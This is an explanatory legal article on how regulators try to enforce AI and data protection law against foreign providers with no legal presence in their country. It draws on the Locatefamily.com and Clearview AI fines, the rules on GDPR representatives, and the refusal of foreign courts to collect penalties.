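# Enforcing AI safety obligations on providers with no legal presence in the country

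## Why a regulator's orders stop at the border

Laws on artificial intelligence and online services often apply to companies that have no office in the country that passed them. The European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) work this way, as does the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. Making these companies obey is harder, because inspectors, bailiffs and police officers have no authority outside their own country.

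Suppose an American company runs a chatbot on servers in California, and a million people in the EU use it through a website and an app. The company has no legal presence in the EU, meaning no subsidiary, branch or office, and its staff and money are in the United States. Under the AI Act, the company is the chatbot's provider. The Act defines a provider as a person or company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A European regulator suspects that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and wants to see the company's safety tests.

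### Making rules and enforcing them

Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its law to people and conduct, including some abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel compliance, and it normally ends at the border. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza et al., 2024), a joint paper by European and Chinese scholars, explains that a state may enforce its law on another state's territory only with that state's consent. The state needs this consent even when it has the authority to apply its law to conduct there.

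The distinction between applying a law to acts abroad and enforcing it there goes back to a 1927 judgment. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that international law did not generally forbid states to apply their laws to acts abroad, but that a state could not "exercise its power in any form" on another's territory without a rule permitting it. The bar on enforcement abroad still stands, and international law has since become stricter about rule-making. A government now needs some link to the foreign conduct it regulates, and one widely used link is that the conduct has substantial effects inside its territory.

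The EU can require the American company to test its chatbot for dangerous advice, but it cannot send an inspector to California to check. An invitation from the company would not be enough, because the American government has to consent. Kastlová (2024) makes this point in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, a study for the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators coordinate their work.

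### How a foreign company comes under the law

The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services, including free ones, to people there or monitors their behaviour. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough. A local language or currency may show that the company means to serve them, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). The GDPR would probably cover a chatbot with a French interface and prices in euros, but it might not cover an English-language hobby project that a few people in Lyon have found.

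*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, wherever those providers are. Placing a product on the market means making it available there for the first time. Under *Article 3*, even a free product, such as a chatbot, can count as "available" if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity.

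For AI systems, the Act also applies where people use the system's output in the EU, even if nobody supplies the system there. *Recital 22*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that without this rule a European firm could escape the Act by sending its data to a contractor abroad, who would run a high-risk system on it and return only the results. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) describes a case the rule may cover, in which a European lender relies on a credit score that a company generates in Lagos or Nairobi.

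Ofcom, the regulator responsible for Britain's Online Safety Act, considers that the Act applies to services that have British users or target the British market, wherever they operate, according to the law firm Burges Salmon in *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*.

Lawyers disagree about how far such tests can go. Kastlová argues that international law allows regulation based on effects only if they are substantial, while the GDPR's test is whether the company targets people in the EU, which it can do with few users and little effect. Defenders of the wide reach reply that several other countries make similar claims over data, and that people can now cause harm remotely that once required their physical presence. The dispute matters in practice because a foreign court that finds the claim excessive has a reason to refuse to help. The chatbot company,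 with a million European users, would struggle to deny a substantial effect, but the claim is weaker against a developer whose output reaches a single customer in Europe. A company can always deny that the law covers it at all, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did at first with EU law.

### Serving papers and inspecting premises

Enforcement usually begins with a document such as a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, often backed by fines. If the company has an office in the territory, the regulator can deliver the request there quickly. If not, the regulator has to send it abroad, where its force depends partly on the receiving country's law. The Hague Service Convention of 1965 sets out ways to deliver legal papers abroad in civil and commercial matters, but not every country has joined it. Sending the request also raises a question of principle.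 According to van Benthem and colleagues, an order to one named recipient may already be an act of enforcement, whereas issuing general rules is rule-making.

American opponents of European regulation have taken up this point. *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website* (Byrne, 2025) argues that if American courts confirm that notices e-mailed from Europe do not bind Americans, it will become difficult to enforce the Online Safety Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms). Byrne has an interest in the outcome because he represents the message board 4chan against Ofcom. But careless delivery can hurt a regulator even before a neutral judge, because lack of notice is one of the standard grounds on which American courts may refuse to recognise a foreign judgment.

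Inspection is a clearer case. Privacy regulators in the EU have the power to enter premises and carry out audits, but they cannot use it in California without American consent. Kastlová notes that some authorities have audited companies abroad with the host government's agreement.

The regulator can open the chatbot and question it from its own offices. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of international law in cyberspace, treats a state as acting within its own territory when it looks at publicly available data, even if the server is abroad. Such testing may well show that the chatbot gives bad advice, but it will not show what the company's engineers knew or what their own tests found before release.

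### Why foreign courts will not collect the fine

Suppose the company ignores the letters and the regulator fines it €10 million. The regulator can seize only what the company owns within the territory. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes in *Privacy across borders* that "fine enforcement ends at the border". The regulator would need an American court to seize money from a bank account in San Francisco, and American courts do not enforce foreign fines or taxes.

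Courts have long refused to enforce another country's penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished a judgment that punishes an offence against the public from one that gives a remedy to an injured person. A court classifies the judgment by the purpose of the payment, regardless of whether the foreign law is labelled civil or criminal. English courts follow a similar rule, which the standard textbook, *Dicey, Morris & Collins*, extends to any "other public law of a foreign state". Kastlová finds the same approach in most jurisdictions.

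Most US states have also written the rule into statute. By May 2026, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, 38 states and the District of Columbia had adopted one of two model laws that make it fairly easy to enforce foreign money judgments, except those for taxes, fines and penalties. Judges in the other twelve states reach much the same result through case law. The rule itself comes from judges, and some federal courts treat the part about taxes as federal law that overrides state law. *The Penal and Revenue Rules, State Law, and Federal Preemption* argues that the rule is state law, in which case a state legislature could presumably drop it.

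Judges give two main reasons for refusing to collect foreign fines. The first is that collecting another government's fines would advance that government's interests, which is not a court's job. The second is that a court that enforced only some foreign fines would have to examine the policy behind each one and risk offending the governments it refused. For example, a judge who collected privacy fines for France would eventually have to explain why the court would not collect another country's censorship fines.

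The case closest to the chatbot example involved Yahoo. French anti-racism groups sued the company because people were selling Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, and a French court ordered it to block French users from the listings or face a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo asked an American court to declare the orders unenforceable. In 2006 a federal appeals court found the request premature, partly because the French court had never imposed a penalty. It added that American courts were "exceedingly unlikely" to enforce one. That remark did not decide the case, but Kastlová thinks American courts would very probably refuse to enforce European privacy fines too, and knows of no American court that has enforced a foreign penalty out of courtesy alone. Several European fines against the American facial recognition company Clearview AI have gone unpaid.

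American courts are more willing to enforce foreign orders for compensation than foreign penalties. In 2001 an Arizona court recognised an order for nearly $500,000 in favour of the securities regulator of Alberta, in Canada, because the money covered the costs of an investigation. A New York court had earlier enforced a German administrative order to repay an award. A regulator may therefore find it easier to recover its costs than to collect a fine, and people harmed by the chatbot can sue for damages at home and seek to enforce the judgment in America. But the American court will ask whether the company had enough contact with the country that issued the judgment, and in 2021 the Supreme Court expressly left open how that test applies to business done over the internet. In a libel case, a federal statute of 2010 bars enforcement unless the company would also have lost under American free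 speech standards.

### Treaties and cooperation between regulators

A treaty can override the rule against enforcing foreign fines, but existing treaties mostly exclude regulators. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention covers civil and commercial judgments but excludes administrative matters and privacy, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. Mutual legal assistance treaties concern crime. A number of them provide for enforcing fines, as Transnational Litigation Blog notes, but under the EU's agreement with the United States, an administrative authority can ask for help only if it expects the case to lead to a criminal prosecution. A breach of safety rules that carries only an administrative fine would not qualify. Since 2000, the US Attorney General has also had discretion to ask a court to enforce certain foreign confiscation orders.

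Regulators also make arrangements with each other. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles most federal consumer privacy cases in the United States, has signed memoranda with the Dutch and Irish data protection authorities and takes part in a wider scheme, the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement. None of these arrangements is binding. The Dutch memorandum covers only practices that both countries prohibit, and a member of the wider scheme can decline a request that conflicts with its domestic law or policy. A regulator can therefore expect the least help with duties that exist only in its own law, which may include new rules on AI.

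Politics can further limit cooperation between regulators. In 2024 Kastlová recommended the FTC as the best American contact for European regulators. The FTC has since warned companies against complying with foreign censorship requirements, and Burges Salmon report that it named the Online Safety Act. Cooperation on AI is even weaker. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries, found that the exchange of risk information across borders was one of the most evident gaps.

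### What the regulator wants from the company

How much these obstacles matter depends on what the regulator wants from the provider. Getting information requires the most cooperation, because internal test results and training records exist only inside the company. Getting the product changed requires nearly as much, because only the provider can retrain the model behind its chatbot, and the regulator then has to find out whether the fix worked.

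Withdrawal means stopping further supply of a product that is on the market. Others can achieve nearly the same result without the provider's help, for instance when an app store removes an app. Recall aims to have a product that has already reached its users returned, taken out of service or disabled. The EU AI Act defines both terms only for AI systems. However, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model withdraw or recall the model, and the Act's list of definitions does not explain what that involves.

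The difference hardly matters for the chatbot, because the company can achieve both by closing the service to European users. It matters a great deal for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. The provider can take down its download page, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

Money is unusual in that the regulator can take it without any cooperation from the company, provided the money is somewhere within reach.

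### The levers

A regulator facing a company with no legal presence has roughly six ways to apply pressure:

- A local representative. The law can oblige the company to appoint someone in the territory to deal with the authorities. Under the AI Act this person is the authorised representative. The company has to make the appointment, so the lever depends on some cooperation at the start.
- Intermediaries, meaning the firms between provider and user, such as app stores, hosting platforms, internet providers and payment companies. Many of them do have offices in the territory. Burges Salmon mention court orders that make British internet providers block a site. Cloud companies could also check customers and cut off access, Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training*, though this loses force once people run a model on their own machines.
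- Local assets, such as bank balances or property that a court can seize.
- Individual managers. Some breaches of the Online Safety Act are crimes, and the law firm Katten warns in *A (Byrne &) Storm is brewing* that people responsible for them risk arrest if they travel to Britain.
- Foreign courts and authorities, within the limits described above.
- Warnings or bans addressed to users. A government can advise the public against a chatbot or forbid its own staff to install it.

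Several large American AI developers have a subsidiary in the EU, which makes it much easier to enforce orders against them. The regulator can deliver documents to the subsidiary, question its staff and try to seize money from its bank account. The legal scholar Christopher Kuner, cited by Kastlová, thinks GDPR complaints against a company outside the EU are likely to be ineffective unless the company has an establishment in the EU. A subsidiary does not put everything within the regulator's reach, because it is a separate company, and the engineers, the model and most of the money may stay in California. But the parent company still has a reason to comply, since it has an investment in the EU to protect and usually wants to keep doing business there.

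A company with no subsidiary may have no assets or staff in the country for a regulator to seize or question, but the regulator still controls access to its own market. The legal scholar Svantesson has proposed that a state's claim to regulate foreign companies online should extend as far as its "market destroying measures" do, meaning as far as it can shut a company out of its market. The threat of exclusion works on a company that wants the country's customers. Christakis writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the GDPR's reach abroad rests on the assumption that companies will comply to keep their European users, but a company that can grow elsewhere may decide that it does not need them.

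## The GDPR's representative rule and the fine against Locatefamily.com

Article 27 of the GDPR, *Representatives of controllers or processors not established in the Union*, requires companies that are subject to the law but have no office in the EU to appoint a representative in writing, so that European regulators have someone they can reach. The duty covers controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf.

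### What Article 27 requires

The duty to appoint a representative falls mainly on small and medium-sized businesses, according to *€525,000 Fine Under the GDPR* (2021), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken. Big companies usually have an establishment somewhere in the EU and so do not need one.

Public authorities are exempt. A company is also exempt if it processes personal data only occasionally, does not handle sensitive data such as health or criminal records on a large scale, and is unlikely to put people's rights at risk through its processing. The American chatbot company in the earlier example would not qualify, because it handles its users' conversations every day.

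The representative must be in a member state where some of the people whose data the company uses are located, according to AuditFront's *GDPR Art.27*. A company with users in France and Poland needs a representative in only one of those countries and can choose which. The representative helps keep the company's records of how it uses personal data, and deals with regulators and with people who want to see or delete their data. The company must also put the representative's name and contact details in its privacy policy, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Locatefamily.com Fined EUR 525,000 for Failure to Appoint an EU Representative* (2021).

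A company that fails to appoint a representative risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is half the GDPR's top penalty of €20 million or 4%.

Before the GDPR, a 1995 EU directive already required a foreign company to appoint a representative if it used equipment in a member state to process data. Very few companies seem to have done so, according to IAPP's *Representatives under Art. 27 of the GDPR*. In 2014 the Dutch data protection authority took action against WhatsApp for having no representative in the Netherlands. According to Wilson Sonsini, WhatsApp set up an establishment in Ireland before the fine became final, so it no longer needed a representative. WhatsApp had a large European user base and good reason to settle the matter, but the authority's next target, Locatefamily.com, was much harder to bring into compliance.

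### The case against Locatefamily.com

Locatefamily.com is a free website that publishes names, addresses and sometimes phone numbers so visitors can find relatives and friends they have lost touch with. Fasken put the total at more than 350 million names. About 700,000 of the people listed were in the Netherlands, and many did not know how the site had got their details. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021) warned that such a list could help people commit identity fraud or turn up at a stranger's door.

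The authority received 19 complaints about the site between May 2018 and July 2019, and by 2021 it referred to dozens. People complained that the site had ignored or mishandled their deletion requests, and that it had no representative in the EU.

The authority wrote to the site to ask where it was based. The operators answered that they had no office, representative or business relationships in the EU and offered no services there. When pressed, they said they were "puzzled" that the authority needed to know their location, according to Van Der Eijk and Steenbruggen, in *Fin(d)ing Dutch DPA imposes €525,000 fine*. The authority then asked its counterparts in other EU countries, which knew of no representative but had also received complaints. It traced the site to a web host in Canada and asked the Canadian privacy commissioner for help. Even with that help, it never found out where the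 operators were.

The authority fined the site €525,000 in December 2020 and announced the fine the following May. Lawyers who followed the case believed it was the first fine in the EU for failing to appoint a representative. It was the standard amount for this breach under the Dutch fining rules, which allow fines of €300,000 to €750,000. The authority could have increased the fine because the operators had stopped answering, but it did not.

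The authority also ordered the site to appoint a representative by 18 March 2021 or pay another €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. The extra penalty would reach that limit after twelve weeks, leaving the site little reason to comply later.

The weakest part of the decision is its explanation of why the GDPR applied. The authority relied on the site offering its service in the Netherlands and eight other EU countries, where people had complained about it. PONT Data&Privacy's *(Almost) every non-EU organization is covered by the AVG, right?* (2021) (AVG is the Dutch name for the GDPR) objects that complaints and a website that Europeans can open do not prove that the operators meant to serve Europeans, which is the legal test. The site's home page provided better evidence, since it showed notices from people in named countries who were looking for someone. Van Der Eijk and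 Steenbruggen suspect that the authority argued the point so briefly partly because the operators never responded to its investigation report. A court might have asked for more if the site had appealed.

### What the fine achieved

With the extra penalty, the site owed €645,000. It had not paid by January 2022, when a spokesperson for the authority confirmed the new total to the news service MLex. Kroet (2022) reported in *Locatefamily.com sees GDPR fine increased over refusal to pay* that the site was still refusing to reveal where it operated.

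Van Der Eijk and Steenbruggen had expected the authority to have trouble collecting the fine. Agreements between countries on enforcing penalties are patchy and hard to use against a debtor whose location is unknown. Even if the authority had found the operators in Canada, a court there would probably have applied the usual rule against collecting foreign fines. The authority's best chance was to find something the site owned in the Netherlands, such as a bank account or money that a Dutch firm owed it.

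The site did delete people's details in most cases where the Dutch authority intervened for them. PONT Data&Privacy mentions that it also met some requests from Ireland and France. Deleting a few entries was probably little trouble for the operators, whereas appointing a representative would have given every EU regulator a permanent address for further demands.

The site's later correspondence with Latvia's data protection authority followed the same pattern. Twice in 2022 the site told the authority that EU law did not apply to it, though it offered to delete the data of anyone who complained, according to the authority's January 2023 decision, *Par korektīvā līdzekļa piemērošanu* (Datu valsts inspekcija, 2023). The site also argued that it had taken its data from public sources before the GDPR came into force, and that the people listed had consented. The authority rejected both arguments.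 It had found 13,323 Latvian residents on the site and no sign of a representative.

The authority chose not to fine the site because it considered an order the milder measure. It ordered the operators to delete all data on Latvian residents by 1 March 2023, and sent the decision to an e-mail address because it had no name or street address for them. There seems to be no public record of whether the site obeyed the order, ever paid the Dutch fine or appointed a representative.

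### Is the representative liable for the company's breaches?

If a regulator could fine the representative for the company's breaches, it would no longer have to collect money abroad. Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR allows this, because of recital 80 in its preamble. According to the recital, appointing a representative does not affect the company's own responsibility or liability. But under its last sentence, the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company breaks the law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that some lawyers have taken this to mean that a representative may have to face penalties and legal claims in the company's place.

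The European Data Protection Board leaned towards that reading at first. Its draft *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2018) would have let regulators fine representatives and hold them liable in the same way as the companies they acted for. The Board dropped the idea after a public consultation. Under the final version (2019), a representative is directly liable only for its own duties, which are to keep records and to answer regulators' requests for information. According to A&L Goodbody's *EDPB publishes finalised Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*, regulators can still start proceedings against the company through its representative.

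The final guidelines therefore help a regulator start a case, because it can deliver its papers inside the EU and penalise a representative that does not answer. But a representative can hand over only what the company gives it, and an outside firm is unlikely to hold internal test results or engineers' e-mails. The company itself owes the fine for the underlying breach, so the regulator still has to collect it abroad.

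An English court considered the same question in 2021, in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions*. An American company, World Compliance Inc, ran a database that included a profile of the claimant, Baldo Sansó Rondón. It had appointed a British company, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, as its representative under Article 27. Rondón sued the representative over the American company's alleged breaches, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers* recounts. He wanted compensation, and he wanted other people in the database to be told they were in it.

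Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim. According to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, she held that the last sentence of recital 80 had to be read with the rest of the recital, and that lawmakers who wanted representatives to be liable would have said so more clearly in the binding articles. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that she also saw a practical difficulty. A representative that stood in for the company would need the power to carry out whatever a court ordered, or to make the company do so, and LexisNexis could not necessarily change a database that another company ran.

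In passages quoted in EDPO's *England and Wales High Court rules that the GDPR Art. 27 Representative*, the judge said the representative has "a considerably fuller role than a mere postbox", with the task of making the company accessible to local people and cooperating with local regulators.

The judgment carries weight because it interprets the EU's own text, but it does not bind courts in the EU. It may not have been the final ruling in England either, as the Court of Appeal was reportedly due to hear the case in early 2022.

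Holding representatives liable would strengthen the rule. A regulator would have someone within reach who could pay, and representatives would have a reason to examine their clients and drop those that broke the law. The main objection is that few firms would accept the work if a client's breach could cost them millions of euros, and those that did would charge for the risk. According to a law firm summary published by JD Supra before the planned appeal, the British version of the rule might become less practical and more expensive.

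The objection is strong because the extra cost would fall on companies that obey the rule. If a company refuses to appoint a representative, as Locatefamily.com did, the regulator has no representative to fine. Making representatives liable might also bring in less money than supporters expect. Article 27 does not require representatives to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance, so a foreign company could appoint a small firm with almost nothing to seize.

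### Compliance and the market for representatives

It is unclear how many foreign companies have appointed a representative. An outsider can check a single company by reading its privacy policy. But the Dutch authority had to ask its counterparts whether Locatefamily.com had a representative in another country, which suggests there was no central list.

In the GDPR's first years, a company that ignored the duty ran little risk. The law became enforceable in May 2018, and the Dutch fine came more than two and a half years later. DataRep's *LocateFamily.com fined €525,000* describes enforcement against companies outside the EU as almost entirely limited to giants such as Google and Facebook. Those companies have offices in the EU and need no representative, so the cases against them did little to test Article 27.

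Regulators have used the article since then. The Dutch authority cited it in its 2024 decision against the facial recognition company Clearview AI (EDPB, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*), and Greece's regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek to appoint a representative.

A company can comply without hiring staff in Europe by paying a firm such as DataRep, Prighter or the Brussels-based EDPO to act as its representative. The law firm Bird & Bird, where Van Der Eijk and Steenbruggen work, also offers representation. Brexit gave these firms a second service to sell, because Britain kept its own version of the rule, *Representatives of controllers or processors not established in the United Kingdom*. A company that serves both markets from elsewhere often needs one representative in the EU and another in Britain. The AI Act has a separate representative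 requirement for some providers.

These firms also wrote much of the commentary on the Locatefamily.com case, and they benefit if ignoring the duty looks dangerous. Prighter's *Commentary on the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposing a fine* claimed that the lack of a representative had cost the site "very dearly", although the site had not paid as of January 2022. Van Der Eijk and Steenbruggen were more candid. They advised foreign companies to check whether they needed a representative, but acknowledged that the case showed how difficult enforcement was in practice.

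## Clearview AI: European fines against a company with no office there

The Dutch authority never found the people behind Locatefamily.com, but Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, is easy to find. Its lawyers have been arguing its case in British courts since 2022. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have fined it a total of roughly €100 million, according to Biometric Update, yet there is no sign that it has paid any of the fines.

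### A search engine for faces

Clearview's programs copy photographs from public websites, together with any caption, the name on the social media profile and a link to the page. According to the First-tier Tribunal's British ruling in *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), software then discards the pictures that contain no face and turns each remaining face into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar faces have similar numbers.

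A police officer who wants to identify someone uploads a photograph. The software calculates a vector for the face, compares it with stored vectors and shows the officer up to 120 similar pictures, each with a link to its source. The links may lead the officer to the person's name, job, friends and whereabouts. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. The Dutch authority later put the total at more than 30 billion, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

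Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it, partly because it does no business in Europe. When France fined the company in 2022, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, responded that it had no clients or premises there (Fortune, 2024). But the GDPR also applies to companies whose use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, so Clearview also argues that it does not monitor anyone. It says that it only matches pictures, that any monitoring is done by its clients, and that European law cannot regulate those clients' work because they are foreign police forces and security agencies.

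European regulators also have little leverage over Clearview's business. The company collects photographs of Europeans but earns its income elsewhere, so banning it from the European market would cost it no revenue. Its servers are in Virginia, where a European regulator cannot order a hosting company to switch them off.

### The fines and the response

The table lists the main European decisions. The sum for Italy and Greece is estimated by subtracting the other fines from the total of about €100 million.

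| Country | Date of decision | Sum | Orders, payment and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) | Order to delete data. Clearview has appealed against both the order and the fine. |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Order to stop using data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete it. No proof of compliance by the deadline. |
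| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | Extra penalty for ignoring the 2022 order. Clearview had paid neither sum by May 2023. |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with further penalties of up to €5.1 million. Unpaid in mid-2025. |
| Italy and Greece | By September 2024 | Roughly €35–40 million together | Unpaid, and Clearview was still using Europeans' data in October 2025. |

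France did the most to increase the pressure over time. Its regulator, the CNIL, gave Clearview two months to comply with the 2022 order, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. After that, the company owed €100,000 for each day of delay, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*, so the additional €5.2 million covers 52 days. A CNIL spokesperson told TechCrunch that Clearview had paid none of the penalties and was still not complying. A daily penalty puts pressure on a company only if it expects to pay eventually, so it adds none if the company has already decided to ignore the original fine.

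The Dutch authority was able to learn from the French case. According to the EDPB, it found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the faces of people in the Netherlands, had not informed them, had not answered two people who asked what data it held on them, and had no EU representative. The authority also treated the earlier European sanctions as evidence that Clearview was acting deliberately, because the company had carried on after receiving them.

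Clearview did not formally object to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable (2024). In a press statement reprinted by Tech Monitor, the company said the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". It may well be right that the decision is unenforceable, because American courts do not collect foreign fines. Werner (2024) wrote in an August 2025 update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* that the fine was still unpaid and the extra penalties were building up.

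CyberInsider reported in 2025 that Clearview had appealed only in Britain, and that in the other countries it had neither paid the fines nor stopped using Europeans' data. As a result, no court has tested the EU regulators' decisions against Clearview's arguments.

Austria's regulator was more lenient. It ordered Clearview to delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, but imposed no fine or general ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at noyb, the Vienna-based campaign group that published the decision, objected that the same reasoning probably applied to everyone else in Austria. People would have to complain one at a time, and most do not know they are in the database.

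Regulators outside Europe faced the same obstacles. In February 2021, Canada told Clearview to stay out of the country (Fortune, 2021). According to Castro-Edwards's *Clearview AI Inc wins appeal against £7.5m Information Commissioner's Office fine*, a joint investigation by the Australian and British privacy regulators led to the British fine. A joint investigation lets two authorities share the fact-finding, but it gives neither the power to collect money in New York.

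### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Clearview appealed against the British decision in June 2022. It denied breaking the law and argued that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had no authority over it. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, considered the question of authority first. It held a hearing in November 2022 and ruled for Clearview in October 2023.

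The tribunal first asked whether anyone was monitoring behaviour. It reasoned that a description of behaviour contains a verb. Behaviour therefore includes where a person is, what they are doing and whom they meet, but not their height or name. Clearview's search results could reveal such behaviour. For example, the service had helped the authorities find a wanted person who had posted travel plans online.

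The police were therefore monitoring people, but the tribunal found that Clearview itself was not, because sorting faces by their numbers doesn't reveal what anyone does. Clearview's database existed only to make its clients' monitoring possible, however, and this was enough of a connection for the GDPR to apply. The tribunal worried that a company could otherwise avoid the law by collecting the data itself and leaving the monitoring to another firm.

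Clearview won on a different point. The GDPR excludes the use of data for activities that EU law does not govern, and both sides accepted that British and EU law could not govern what foreign governments do. The tribunal found that Clearview's clients were all law enforcement or national security bodies, or their contractors, and concluded that the company's own processing was outside the GDPR's scope too.

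That finding rested largely on evidence from Clearview's general counsel, Thomas Mulcaire. The ICO cross-examined him but called no witnesses and could not contradict what he said about the clients. It pointed out that Clearview could start selling to private companies again at any time. The tribunal replied that it had to judge the service as it stood when the ICO issued the fine.

If the ruling had stood, a foreign company could have avoided British data protection law by selling only to foreign governments. The ICO appealed, and a three-judge panel of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated*.

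The judges held that the exclusion covers only matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security. Lawyers on opposing sides had compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with people who had never joined. Foreign governments also do not need the exclusion, because international law already gives them immunity.

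That immunity can sometimes extend to a private company that acts as a government's agent. Clearview could not use it, because it had told the judges that it was not anyone's agent. It had stressed its independence from its clients to support its argument that it played no part in their monitoring. The judges found no authority for giving immunity to an independent business that sells a service to a foreign state.

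They also read "monitoring" more broadly than the first tribunal had. Automatically collecting and sorting data can count as monitoring if somebody may later use the data to profile people, even if no human is watching. On that reading, Clearview may itself be monitoring the people in its database.

Clearview also made an argument that is relevant to every law with foreign reach. Its barrister, Anya Proops, relied on the principle that courts should normally assume Parliament does not mean to regulate people abroad, partly because trying to do so would be futile. The Upper Tribunal did not dispute the principle but did not think it helped Clearview, because the GDPR expressly applies to some companies outside the EU, so the difficulty of collecting a fine was no reason to read the law narrowly.

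Proops also cited a 2021 Supreme Court case in which the statute lacked such wording. The Serious Fraud Office had ordered KBR, an American company with no corporate presence in Britain, to produce documents held abroad. The court ruled that the office had no power to do so, because nothing in the statute clearly extended its power to foreign companies with no presence in Britain. A regulator that wants safety test results from a foreign AI developer could run into the same problem if the law requires the developer to be safe but does not require it to hand over documents from abroad.

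The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled a three-day hearing from 19 October 2026. According to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026), the judges had to consider whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes it outside the law. The campaign group Privacy International, which supported the ICO in court, argued that the whole appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people in Britain.

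There seems to be no judgment yet, more than four years after the fine. If Clearview loses, the case is due to go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which would consider for the first time whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was appropriate. *The Data Brief*, written by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, remarked in 2025 that almost three and a half years had passed since the fine, and that this showed how hard it is to regulate global technology companies.

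The appeal produced information that the ignored fines had not. To win on jurisdiction, Clearview had to explain under questioning how it collects photographs, how large its database is, and how it can exclude images from a particular place. A regulator that cannot compel a foreign company to answer questions may still learn a good deal if the company chooses to fight in the courts of the regulator's country. But the company decides which witness to send, and the regulator may have no independent evidence to check the answers against.

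### Pursuing the managers

When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable and fine them. In his view, directors are already liable if they know that their company is violating the GDPR, have the power to stop it and choose not to. Computable reported that the authority was considering this step in case the fines against the company could not be collected.

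A fine on a director is hard to collect for much the same reason as a fine on the company, so it is most useful against someone with property in Europe.

Criminal law can put pressure on people who own nothing in Europe. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose Clearview's executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some violations a crime, as CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains.

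Managers can be arrested when they travel, even if their company has no office to raid. If an Austrian court issued an arrest warrant, the police could detain a Clearview executive who landed in Vienna without asking an American judge. DailyAI's *Clearview AI fined $33m for facial recognition image scraping* (2024) made a similar point about the Dutch plan. It cited the recent arrest of Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, as proof that such threats are serious.

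A complaint does not by itself lead to a warrant, however. Anyone can ask prosecutors to investigate, and it is unclear whether the Austrian prosecutors have taken the case up. They would have to show what particular people at the company knew and did. Clearview has publicly disputed that the GDPR applies to it, so its managers could hardly claim not to know about the law. They could say that they honestly believed it did not apply, and for two years a British tribunal's ruling supported that view. The ruling does not bind an Austrian court, but it would help a manager accused of deliberately breaking the law. This defence became weaker when the Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling.

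If the managers stay at home, Austria would have to ask the United States to extradite them. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which would be difficult to show for copying photographs from public websites. The threat is therefore mainly a travel restriction. Clearview has no European customers to visit, so its executives could avoid the continent, though they would miss some conferences and holidays. The same restriction would be a much bigger problem for the head of an AI company that sells to European banks and negotiates with European governments.

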